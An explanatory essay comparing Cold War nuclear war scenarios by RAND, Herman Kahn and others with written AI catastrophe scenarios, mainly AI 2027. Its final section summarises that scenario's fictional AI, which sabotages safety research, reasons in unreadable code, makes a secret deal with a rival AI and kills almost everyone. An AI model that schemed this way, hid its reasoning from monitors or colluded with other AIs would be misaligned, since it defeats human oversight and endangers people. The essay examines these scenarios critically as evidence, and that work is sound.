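# Cold War nuclear war scenarios and the credibility of AI catastrophe scenarios

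## The problem of evidence for a war that had never happened

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and how other states might stop them. It took shape in the United States between 1945 and the mid-1960s, largely through the work of civilian physicists, mathematicians, economists and political scientists on military contracts. They mainly studied nuclear war between two countries that both had the bomb, which had never happened and still hasn't. They nevertheless had to advise the government on how many bombers to buy and where to put them, using indirect evidence from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, weapons tests and the air campaigns of the Second World War.

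### The evidence in hand by the mid-1950s

American investigators surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki after the attacks of 6 and 9 August 1945. The Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that had built the bomb, published what security restrictions allowed in *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* begins by stating that the available facts about the bomb as a weapon came from what it had done to those two cities.

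Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a small and unusual sample. Nagasaki had tunnel shelters for about 30 percent of its people, but the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about 400 were inside when the bomb exploded. The casualty figures therefore describe a population that was almost entirely unprotected, and anyone estimating how many lives shelters would save in Chicago had to extrapolate.

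The record of ordinary bombing was much larger than that of atomic bombing. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report on Japan (1946) put civilian casualties from nine months of air attack, atomic bombs included, at about 806,000, of whom some 330,000 died. The first great fire raid on Tokyo, on 9 March 1945, accounted for about 185,000 of the casualties. The destruction of a city therefore had precedents. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Bernard Brodie (1946) argued that explosives and incendiaries could wreck a city as thoroughly as an atomic bomb, and that the real change was that a war might now be over in days. Brodie, who later worked at RAND, told American officers to be ready to dismiss their hard-won wartime experience as possibly irrelevant.

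Weapons tests supplied the best measurements. *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (Norris and Cochran 1994) counts 1,051 American tests. A test shows what a weapon does to the objects around it, and Brodie saw the limits of this before the first peacetime test. The military planned to explode atomic bombs near some 97 naval vessels in the summer of 1946, presumably to learn how well ships could protect themselves by spreading out. Brodie thought the exercise was useful but beside the point, because a country that had lost its cities and factories might have little use for a fleet, even if its ships survived. He expected the argument over the test results to obscure this.

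Nobody could measure how a nuclear war would start, grow or end. Blast measurements could not show whether a leader would fire on a warning that might be false, or whether either side would stop after the first few bombs. Brodie pointed out that Washington held the whole executive branch, the successors to the presidency and the top military command, so one bomb might throw the country's resistance into complete confusion. It might equally leave nobody with the authority to make peace. James Digby, an analyst and manager at RAND for forty years, recalled in RAND's anniversary essay collection *Project AIR FORCE* (1996) that history could teach the nuclear strategists only a limited amount.

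### RAND and the science of warfare

RAND (short for "research and development") tried harder than any other organisation to make up for the missing evidence. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted civilian scientists to keep working on military problems after it ended. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) reports that RAND was running by March 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company. It became an independent nonprofit corporation in Santa Monica, California, in 1948, and the Air Force supplied most of its money until 1962. It was the model for the modern think tank. Its researchers fiercely guarded their independence, and many thought their mission was to save the human race.

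The early ambition was a complete "science of warfare". John Williams, who headed the mathematicians, argued in 1947 that the success of scientific method on small, isolated parts of the last war justified trying it on the whole subject. This was a large extrapolation, because analysts improving bombing patterns could learn from the results of thousands of sorties but had no comparable results for a whole nuclear war.

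In December 1946, RAND's "Military Worth" section met its consultants to plan a research programme, and they disagreed about how closely to stick to hard data. Samuel Wilks, a Princeton mathematician, wanted to stay close to data on the number of weapons, their physical effects and the countermeasures against them. He said that the further an analysis moved from such data, the less reliable its results would be. Olaf Helmer, a RAND mathematician trained as a philosopher, wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty, including uncertainty about human behaviour. The group ended up closer to Helmer's position. Hounshell credits that choice with some of RAND's most outstanding research, but it also committed RAND to questions for which the data Wilks wanted did not exist.

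The section soon split into departments of mathematics, economics and social science. In the first half of 1949, mathematics received 12 percent of the research budget, social science 11 percent and economics 6 percent, while the missile, electronics and aircraft departments received 62 percent. The mathematicians had high hopes for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent chooses. A single nuclear exchange between two enemies looked much like the theory's simplest case, but real conditions proved too hard to formalise. Charles Hitch, who ran the economics department, called the theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes.

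Mathematicians and social scientists continued to disagree through the 1950s. Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's war games, describes one camp that hoped to predict international politics with quantitative methods and another that thought the subject was closer to an art, learned by exercising judgment. The quantitative approach came to dominate American thinking about deterrence. The work also spread to other institutions. Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist known for his scenarios of nuclear war, left and in 1961 helped found the Hudson Institute, a think tank in New York State that studied defence and the long-range future.

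### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Brodie worked out the logic in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. A government gains very little by destroying its enemy's cities if it expects to lose its own a few hours or days later. The attacker doesn't have to be certain of retaliation, only to believe there is a good chance of it: "The prediction is more important than the ..." Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, now had to be to avert them.

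Owning nuclear weapons is not enough to deter an attack. Suppose a country keeps its bombers on a few airfields within the enemy's reach. The bombers can retaliate if they have enough warning to take off, but a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground, and an enemy who knows this has much less to fear. The country that owns the bombers knows it too, so in a crisis it has a reason to send them before it loses them. Each side then has grounds to suspect that the other is about to attack. The remedy is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

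In the early 1950s the United States was close to the bad case. Its first jet bombers had a short range, so many were kept at overseas bases near the Soviet Union. Carl Builder, another of the RAND analysts in the 1996 volume, writes that Air Force planners assumed they would get enough warning to launch first. A RAND team under Albert Wohlstetter urged them to plan instead for a force that could survive a surprise attack and then hit back. The idea of "crisis stability" came from the same line of thought. RAND's *Our History* explains it as avoiding actions that could alarm the other side into considering nuclear weapons.

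### Belief, use and accuracy

It is easy to confuse whether people believed this kind of analysis, whether officials acted on it, and whether it was right, but answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

In RAND's first report, in May 1946, its engineers concluded that the United States could put a satellite into orbit with existing technology. They were right, but RAND's Builder concedes that the study got little attention at the time. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik eleven years later. The Air Force at first resisted Wohlstetter's work on bomber bases, but heeded his argument around 1960, when it took up the case for moving its Atlas missile launchers from the surface into underground silos. No surprise attack ever came, so nobody found out how the bombers or the silos would have fared.

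Public mockery did not much reduce RAND's policy credibility, meaning the readiness of officials to act on its analyses. In 1961 the folk singer Malvina Reynolds recorded "The RAND Hymn", about researchers who play games using other people's lives as counters. In the same year Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense, and he soon made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller and hired several more RAND analysts. By the time RAND's first president announced his retirement, Time's *Top Hand at Rand* described the "Rand way of thinking" as a major influence throughout the government.

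An analyst may also urge preparation for an attack he does not think probable. Wohlstetter's best-known article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", warned that deterrence was fragile. Yet Emery cites the historian Ron Robin's conclusion, drawn partly from a 1985 interview, that Wohlstetter had never really believed a Soviet nuclear attack was probable. If so, he helped persuade a government to prepare for a danger he thought remote. The advice could still have been sound, because even a remote chance of losing a country can justify extensive preparations.

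Digby thinks officials listened because many detailed technical studies stood behind the recommendations, on matters such as engine upgrades, radio propagation and the hardening of bases. He was a RAND man writing for a RAND anniversary, but the explanation is plausible. Engineers could check the work on radio waves, but nobody could check the assumptions about what Moscow would do in a crisis, and officials trusted those assumptions partly because of the engineering. A reader of any catastrophe analysis does well to ask which of its parts earned the trust given to the whole.

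### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a sequence of hypothetical events, written to explore how something could happen, with or without a claim that it will. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, definite enough to check later. Kahn insisted on the difference, calling his 1965 "ladder" of 44 steps from crisis to all-out war a "scenario generator", according to Prospect magazine.

In the late 1950s a RAND team wrote a scenario for a limited nuclear war in Iran, in which each side used only some of its weapons. Official thinking at the time dealt only with all-out intercontinental war, and the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, delayed the reports. Once the reports circulated, they helped planners accept that they had to prepare for a limited nuclear war. The study used Iran as a plausible setting and showed that existing plans left out limited nuclear war, so the fact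 that no such war broke out there does not count against it.

Carol Cohn, who studied American defence intellectuals from the inside in the 1980s, observed that limited nuclear war had never taken place and existed only as a system of models and assumptions. In those models, calm, well-informed leaders answered each strike with a precisely measured reply. People who worked within this system came to judge a scenario by its internal logic and lost sight of how likely it was. A coherent scenario shows at most that a path to war exists, and estimating the probability of that path requires other evidence.

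Forecasts can at least be checked against later events, though some more easily than others. Brodie wrote in 1946 that the American monopoly of the bomb was bound to be short-lived, and he was right. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, years earlier than anyone in the American military had predicted. He also wrote that controlled rockets with a range of thousands of miles were "still very much in the future". The United States had such missiles in service before the end of the 1950s, but his phrase is too vague to tell whether he was wrong. A writer for the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2014) acknowledges that Brodie made some incorrect predictions but considers nobody more prescient about the nuclear future.

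Other forecasts cannot be checked at all. An estimate of the deaths in a nuclear war can be compared with an actual count only if the war happens. A warning may also be a self-defeating forecast, one that fails to come true because people acted on it. RAND credits its researchers with theories of deterrence that "helped forestall the use of nuclear weapons". They may have helped, but the same peace would have followed if neither side had ever intended to attack, or if both had been lucky.

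Small probabilities are nearly as hard to check. Suppose the chance of nuclear war between Washington and Moscow had been 1 percent every year since the first Soviet test. The probability of reaching 2026, 77 years later, without a war would be 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46 percent. At a tenth of a percent a year, it would be about 93 percent. The lack of a war is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower estimate, although the two estimates differ tenfold.

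### The same problem for AI

In an AI catastrophe scenario, advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. No such catastrophe has happened, so people who argue that one could must reason, as the nuclear strategists did, from partial evidence and from stories such as AI 2027, a 2025 account of how the next few years of AI development might go. Some people dismiss these scenarios as science fiction, while others draft laws and company safety rules with them in mind.

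Most Americans express concern about an AI catastrophe when pollsters ask about it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 that asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In response, 38 percent said they were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The question sets a low bar, since people can worry about something they think unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken a few months earlier, in which 27 percent called human extinction from AI likely but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. As with nuclear war, belief in the danger often did not lead to action. Neither poll is evidence about whether the danger is real.

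The nuclear analysts had no precedent, so they worked with substitutes. They wrote scenarios, played war games, and did systems analysis, RAND's method of comparing whole military systems by cost and performance under many assumptions. They relied on intelligence estimates of what the other side had, and they calculated the effects of blast, fire and, later, smoke in the atmosphere. They also collected records of accidents and near misses and asked experts for probabilities. People who argue about AI catastrophe now use some version of each of these.

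## Herman Kahn's written scenarios and how they were received

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was the best-known and most mocked author of nuclear war scenarios. He joined RAND in 1947 to work on weapons design and moved to strategy during the 1950s. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1959. It ran to more than 600 pages and sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), an annotated selection from Kahn's nuclear writing. *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) was a shorter book for general readers, and *On Escalation* (1965) dealt with how a crisis might grow into a war.

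Kahn argued against a common belief in the late 1950s that any nuclear war would kill everyone, so planning for one was pointless. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) called such a war an unprecedented but limited catastrophe. If he was right, some nuclear wars would be far worse than others, and a government's preparations could affect how bad a war would be.

### How Kahn built a scenario

*On Thermonuclear War* covers the two real world wars and six imagined ones, which Kahn set at dates between 1951 and 1973. For each date he worked out what weapons and defences the two sides had or might have. He then asked how a war could start, what the attacker would aim at and what would be left. Setting dates kept the analysis specific, because a base safe from the aircraft of 1951 might not survive the missiles of 1961. He also warned against planning only for "U.S.-preferred attacks", Albert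 Wohlstetter's phrase for the attacks that American defences were best prepared to meet.

In *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, Kahn listed four ways a war might begin: by accident, through one side misreading the other, through a government calculating that striking first was its least bad option, or through a third country drawing in the two big powers, which he called catalytic war. He thought people habitually underestimated the danger. In December 1938, Lloyd's of London offered odds of 32 to 1 against war in the following year, and ten of twelve European reporters polled on 7 August 1939 predicted that there would be no war. Hitler invaded Poland on 1 September. Two failures chosen in hindsight don't establish a general bias, but they show that well-informed people can fail to foresee a war that is weeks away.

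Kahn gave his fullest account of what scenarios are for in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), an extract from a book of long-range speculation that he wrote with Anthony Wiener. He argued that a scenario, though not a prediction, draws attention to possibilities that people would otherwise leave out and makes the analyst deal with details that are easy to avoid in an abstract discussion. It can also serve as an artificial case history where real cases are scarce, as they were for nuclear strategists.

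Kahn wanted scenarios to be plausible, meaning that they should start from a reasonable version of the present and that their characters should behave as analysts and policymakers would expect. This is a weak test, because it measures how well a scenario fits what its audience already believes. Kahn saw the problem and told analysts not to confine themselves to the plausible, because events keep happening that nobody would have accepted in a story. On his own account, then, how plausible a scenario seems is poor evidence of whether it will happen.

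### The table of postwar states

The most notorious page of *On Thermonuclear War* contains a table titled "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States". It pairs numbers of American dead with how long the economy would take to recover.

| American dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
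| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people at the time, so the last row describes the death of almost nine in ten. Kahn wanted readers to admit that they preferred some of these outcomes to others. An official who finds 10 million deaths and 80 million deaths equally unthinkable has no reason to spend money on reducing the toll from 80 million to 10 million.

In the chapter, Kahn asks whether the survivors would envy the dead, and answers that they would not, provided the country had prepared. He wrote that a war "would not preclude normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors". His main precedent was the Soviet Union, which lost about a third of its wealth in the Second World War and by his account rebuilt within six years. But the Soviet losses came over several years, and industry east of the fighting kept working. A nuclear attack could do comparable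 damage across the whole country in a day.

The left column of the table lists outcomes that could happen, so it is a set of very short scenarios. The right column is a forecast of how fast an economy would recover from damage no economy had ever suffered, and most of the serious criticism of the book concerned the assumptions behind that forecast.

### The Doomsday Machine

Kahn used an imaginary device, the Doomsday Machine, to attack a real policy. In the passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he supposes that the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life for about $10 billion. Engineers would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off. With the machine in place, no Soviet leader could gain by attacking,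 so it looks like an ideal deterrent.

Kahn listed six qualities of a good deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The Doomsday Machine was not controllable, because if deterrence failed once, for any reason, everyone would die and nobody could intervene. Kahn found that almost everyone he described it to rejected it. He had once been afraid to mention it in case a colonel formally requested one.

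He then described a "Homicide Pact Machine", under which any attack automatically leads each side to destroy the other. Many Americans thought their country's policy was close to this, and many approved of it. Kahn argued that it had many of the Doomsday Machine's faults in a milder form, so anyone who accepted it but rejected the Doomsday Machine needed to explain why. It is a good argument, and it doesn't require an estimate of how likely war is, because it only points out an inconsistency in what people already believe.

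Kahn was confident that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had built a Doomsday Machine or ever would. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND colleague who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, quoted this claim to dispute it, because he had come to think that the two countries' arsenals already amounted to one.

### The escalation ladder

*On Escalation* sets out Kahn's ladder of 44 rungs, which runs from diplomatic gestures to "spasm" war, in which each side fires everything it has. Rung 4 is a "Confrontation of Wills" and rung 12 a large conventional war. Nuclear weapons first go off at rung 15, "Barely Nuclear War", and as the historian Lawrence Freedman pointed out to Prospect, almost thirty ways of using them follow. Attacks on missile sites come well before attacks on cities. Kahn said the ladder showed many fairly continuous paths from a small crisis to a general war, but no one was bound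 to follow any of them. In 1960 he had written as if escalation would probably run out of control, but the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 made managing it step by step look more feasible to him.

Kevin Tebbit, who worked on nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, told Prospect that he and his British colleagues mocked Kahn's escalation ladder as "99 steps to Armageddon". Britain and France didn't have enough weapons to climb it rung by rung. Freedman considers the ladder a powerful metaphor but "too neat", and misleading without Kahn's explanations. Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington security think tank, made the more damaging criticism in *Herman Kahn* (2009). He wrote that American thinking about escalation assumed that Soviet commanders would respect the rungs, and that evidence from after the Cold War proved this "badly mistaken". Kahn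 had partly anticipated this problem, since he also drew up a separate Soviet ladder. His list of options is still useful to people who teach strategy, but as an account of how a war would unfold, it was wrong about the Soviet side.

### The moral objections

James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of Scientific American, reviewed *On Thermonuclear War* in the magazine in 1961. He wondered whether Kahn really existed and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" that taught people how to plan it and justify it. Kahn offered the magazine an article in reply. The editor, Dennis Flanagan, rejected it because he thought it was more useful to think about the thinkable, and Kahn expanded his reply into a book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*.

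In that book he repeated the physicist Leo Szilard's remark that politicians ask why a man said something while scientists ask whether it is true. Kahn thought the second question mattered more for national security. He admitted that nobody could think hard about nuclear war and feel the whole human tragedy of it at the same time. He defended his jokes on similar grounds, arguing that "people in a state of horror are not good analysts".

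Readers disagreed sharply about what sort of book it was. Newman accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality", but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) noted with some surprise that the physicist Ralph Lapp classed him among the disarmers. The American Conservative's *Clown Prince of Nuclear War* reports that Senator Hubert Humphrey, a liberal Democrat, had an abridged version entered in the Congressional Record, and that the socialist Norman Thomas thought Kahn deserved the attention of people who wanted universal disarmament. Lapp's view had some basis, since Kahn argued for arms control and, as his defenders point out, wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

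*The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005), by the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, is the fullest study of his audiences. Kahn was already famous among officers and officials before *On Thermonuclear War* appeared, for briefings that could last three days. He asked his listeners how many lives they were willing to risk to protect the country from surprise attack. Ghamari-Tabrizi calls him the only nuclear strategist who could have made a living as a stand-up comedian. She thinks his fiercest critics slandered him, and compares their campaign to the one against horror comics. But she also criticizes Kahn severely, calling it folly to play down the scientific uncertainties about survival after a war, and worse than folly to sweep aside the morality of fighting one.

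Edmund Levin thought this unfair in *Nuclear Philosopher* (Washington Examiner, 2005), because Kahn wrote constantly about "chilling uncertainties" and said no policymaker could comfortably go to war based on his speculations. Both have a point, because Kahn explained his doubts in prose but put his estimates in tables, which people remember. Kahn himself had warned that numbers might give "an appearance of great certainty".

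*Dr. Strangelove* (1964), Stanley Kubrick's comedy about an accidental nuclear war, permanently linked Kahn's name to the Doomsday Machine. Kubrick took the idea and several lines from *On Thermonuclear War*, and had met Kahn to discuss it. In the film, the Soviet Union has built the machine but not yet told anyone, so it kills everyone without having deterred an attack. Kahn had made a similar criticism of automatic retaliation, but many viewers thought he had recommended the device.

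Kubrick had started with a serious thriller, based on Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958), in which an American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union on his own authority. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, spent an afternoon and evening with two other strategists helping to adapt the plot to the missile age. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," he recalled in Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005). They decided that starting the war took somebody crazy in the Air Force, and at that point Kubrick turned to comedy. Their difficulty is weak evidence that there were few ways for a war to start, since they may have missed some.

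Carol Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) extended the criticism from Kahn to his whole profession. Cohn attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984 and then spent a year among the strategists. They said "collateral damage" for dead civilians and "clean bombs" for weapons that released less radiation. She enjoyed using the vocabulary, but as she became fluent in it, she found it harder to express her own concerns. It had no word for peace, and the nearest term was "strategic stability". When she used ordinary English, the experts treated her as ignorant. Her evidence, one observer's experience of one community, is convincing about how the strategists talked but cannot establish that their language changed any decision. Her argument still bears on evidence as well as morals, because an analysis that can describe only what happens to weapons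 will omit much of what a nuclear war would do to people.

### The objections to the evidence

Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had helped show in 1940 that an atomic bomb was feasible, made the best case against Kahn without questioning his character. In a Spectator review, *Agonising Misappraisal* (1961), he agreed with Kahn that people reasoned sloppily about nuclear war and that experts before 1939 had wrongly expected bombing to make cities uninhabitable. He called Kahn's calculations "no doubt correct" but disputed the assumptions behind them.

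Kahn assumed that the attacker would strike missile and bomber bases and spare cities, which requires rational choices when they are least likely. He also assumed that a working government would ration food and fuel, and that production would fall only in proportion to the resources destroyed, although a shortage of one essential part can stop a whole industry. The most serious problem was that the study had looked at radioactivity, physical destruction and casualties one at a time. Kahn conceded that if all of them happened together, "one cannot help but have some doubts". Peierls was staggered to find this admission on page 92. A country might manage with half its lorries or with half its doctors, but the recovery times in the table depend on how such losses combine.

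*Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Dissent, argued that Kahn gave no reason to believe that any of his scenarios was likely, then used them all to justify endless spending on preparations. In response to the first objection, Kahn wrote that the future is unknown, so critics could hardly be certain that a scenario had no connection with it. He added that they should criticize any unrealistic scenario individually rather than reject the method. This reply supports using scenarios to explore possibilities, but it doesn't support Kahn's requests for money because it doesn't help decide how much to spend on each scenario.

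When military officers objected that Kahn knew nothing about war, he liked to ask them how many thermonuclear wars they had fought recently. This was a fair challenge to their authority, but it didn't establish his own, since he had no experience of thermonuclear war either.

### What became of civil defence

Kahn pushed hardest for civil defence, meaning shelters, food stocks and plans for recovery. He led a RAND study of it in the late 1950s. He suggested digging mines under cities as shelters and building factories underground. According to The American Conservative, he priced a "Cheap Starter Set" at $200 million and a "Luxurious" programme at $20 billion in his lectures.

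President Kennedy came close to funding the small initial civil defence programme that Kahn had proposed. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he asked Congress in a televised address for $207 million for civil defence, mainly to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings. Congress agreed. The following year he asked for nearly $700 million, partly to subsidise new shelters, and got less than a fifth of it. The government kept marking basements as shelters, but the United States never built the national system that Kahn wanted. Even the first request is doubtful evidence of his influence, because the Berlin crisis was reason enough for it and other advisers had wanted shelters for years.

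The campaign also unintentionally gave the public a gut-level sense of how horrible a nuclear war would be, according to *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of Robert McNamara. As Secretary of Defense, McNamara had been saying that 25 million American deaths would be preferable to 75 million, the sort of comparison readers could draw from Kahn's table. This was true, but politically unwise to say after the Berlin and Cuban missile crises.

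Writers disagree about how much influence Kahn had inside the government. Commentary's *Know-It-All*, a friendly review of a biography, says his briefings undoubtedly had a major impact on Pentagon thinking. The American Conservative says he never came close to real power. Both judgements can be true, since he could have changed how officials talked about limited war without getting much of what he asked for. He got plenty of attention for the programme he cared about most, but he had little policy credibility on it.

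### From *Red Alert* to the hotline

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the best candidate for a policy that came out of a written scenario, in this case George's novel *Red Alert*. Somebody gave Schelling a copy on a flight in 1958. He was impressed enough to buy and give away about four dozen more, according to an account by Dan Lindley quoted in Isegoria's *The Genesis of Dr. Strangelove*.

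Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that the novel "exceeds in thoughtfulness any nonfiction available on how war might start". He was struck by how hard the author had made the problem for himself, and by the climax, where the two governments bargain in the last minutes before disaster. Schelling concluded that decisions cause wars, though accidents can trigger those decisions. A second-strike capability also helps, because it gives a leader time to check an alarm. Both sides also need a way to tell each other that an accident was an accident. He called for "facilities for quick negotiation" in an emergency, but didn't specify a direct line between the two leaders. In 1961 he headed a government committee on accidental war and was amazed to learn that no such line existed.

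This is decent evidence that a novel shaped the thinking of one well-placed adviser, but the evidence that it produced the hotline is much weaker. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, reports that people had raised the idea without success as early as 1958. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine Parade, campaigned for a direct telephone line in print, and in 1960 pressed both presidential candidates to support it, as This Day in Quotes recounts. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. The United States formally proposed the link that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and a teletype connection opened on 30 August. Miller credits the crisis, and the dates support that view. The novel and Schelling's article probably helped make the idea available when frightened governments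 needed one, but the hotline would very likely exist even if George had never written the book.

Kahn noticed a change in his audiences. Around 1960 he would ask them what the president should do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York, and most favoured some kind of massive retaliation without further communication. By 1965 an overwhelming majority wanted the president to use the hotline first. Kahn attributed the change to five years of "serious and fictionalized discussions", but the recent Cuban missile crisis may also have influenced his listeners. The only counts of their answers were Kahn's own.

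### Why detail persuades

Scenarios persuade people partly through detail, and detail misleads people about probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

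The two answers cannot both be right. Every future that contains an invasion and a break also contains a break, so the combination can't be more likely than a break alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Adding the invasion makes the story more specific and therefore less probable, but it also gives the break a cause, which makes it easier to imagine.

Different people answered the two questions, so no forecaster contradicted himself, and the experiment does not show which group's estimate was less accurate. The people who saw only the bare question may have put the risk too low because they couldn't think of a reason for a break. Kahn would have said so, since one of his main uses for scenarios was to remind people of such reasons. A detailed story can correct a failure of imagination or make an unlikely event seem likely, and the listener can't tell by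 introspection which has happened.

Sceptics often make the same argument with arithmetic. Suppose a catastrophe needs eight things to happen in turn, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all eight is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent. A listener who finds every step likely will tend to find the whole story likely, even though it fails about five times in six. The result also depends heavily on the chance given to each step. It rises to 43 percent if each step has a 90 percent chance, and falls below 6 percent if each has a 70 percent chance.

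The standard reply is that a catastrophe needs only one route. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 2 percent chance, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. Someone could correctly judge each scenario very unlikely and still be wrong to dismiss the overall danger. A route of eight steps at 61 percent each has a total chance of about 2 percent, so ten long and doubtful stories can add up to a serious risk.

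The total depends heavily on whether the ten routes are independent. If they all need the same unlikely event, such as a leader willing to gamble his country, their risks overlap and the total could be close to 2 percent. A writer who can invent ten routes can also invent a hundred, so a long list proves little until somebody has defended a probability for each entry. Kahn never claimed he could do this. "No one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong," he wrote in *On Escalation*, and he doubted anybody could tell a completely persuasive story about it to a hostile and sceptical audience.

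## Written scenarios of AI catastrophe and how they have been received

The best-known written scenario of an AI catastrophe is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), published online on 3 April 2025. It tells the month-by-month story of a fictional American company that automates its own research and loses control of the AI it builds. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

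Unlike Kahn, Kokotajlo's group wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they put dates and numbers on almost everything so that people could check them later. AI 2027 is therefore both a scenario and a set of forecasts, and readers have often been unsure which they are arguing about. A blog post called *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), for example, describes it as a paper that explores "(or 'predicts')" an AI explosion.

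### How likely the authors thought it was

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its writers worked through the story one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started over. They wrote the catastrophic ending first and later added a more hopeful one in which humans stay in control. Both endings start from the same decision in October 2027.

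In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, its writers explained that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their medians, the dates by which they thought the odds were even, were somewhat later. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. He accepted that the detail made it less likely to come true, but thought specific hypotheses were valuable enough to justify this.

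In January 2026 the group complained that the press had misreported them and said they had never been confident of 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. The complaint was fair, but like Kahn they had made their estimate more prominent than their doubts, putting the year in the title and many of the caveats in footnotes and expandable boxes.

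### From automated research to loss of control

In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027, a model called Agent-3 becomes better than any human at coding, and 200,000 copies of it raise the multiplier to 4. The multiplier reaches 10 by June and about 50 by September, when a later model, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research.

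China steals an earlier model in February 2027. From then on OpenBrain is only a few months ahead, and whenever someone proposes slowing down, others object that China would take the lead.

The misalignment comes from training. OpenBrain writes down the rules it wants its models to follow, but it can't inspect a model to see whether the training worked. It mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it can reward honesty only where somebody can check the answer. Agent-4 ends up pursuing success and treating the rules as an annoying constraint, much as a chief executive might treat regulations. It also reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. The authors concede that if AI systems still reasoned in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be more optimistic.

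OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 has been sabotaging some safety research. When the team adds random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at that research. The evidence is circumstantial, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model. In the catastrophic ending, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it. The successor gains power mainly by being useful to politicians and generals. It then makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI that results from the bargain kills almost everyone.

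These steps rest on different kinds of evidence. Measured trends support the pace of progress up to 2026. AI 2027 calls its account of Agent-4's goals "best-guess speculation" and says there is no consensus on the question in the research literature. The committee's vote is a guess about how ten frightened people would behave. As at RAND, the measurable part can easily make the rest seem more credible.

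### The models behind the dates

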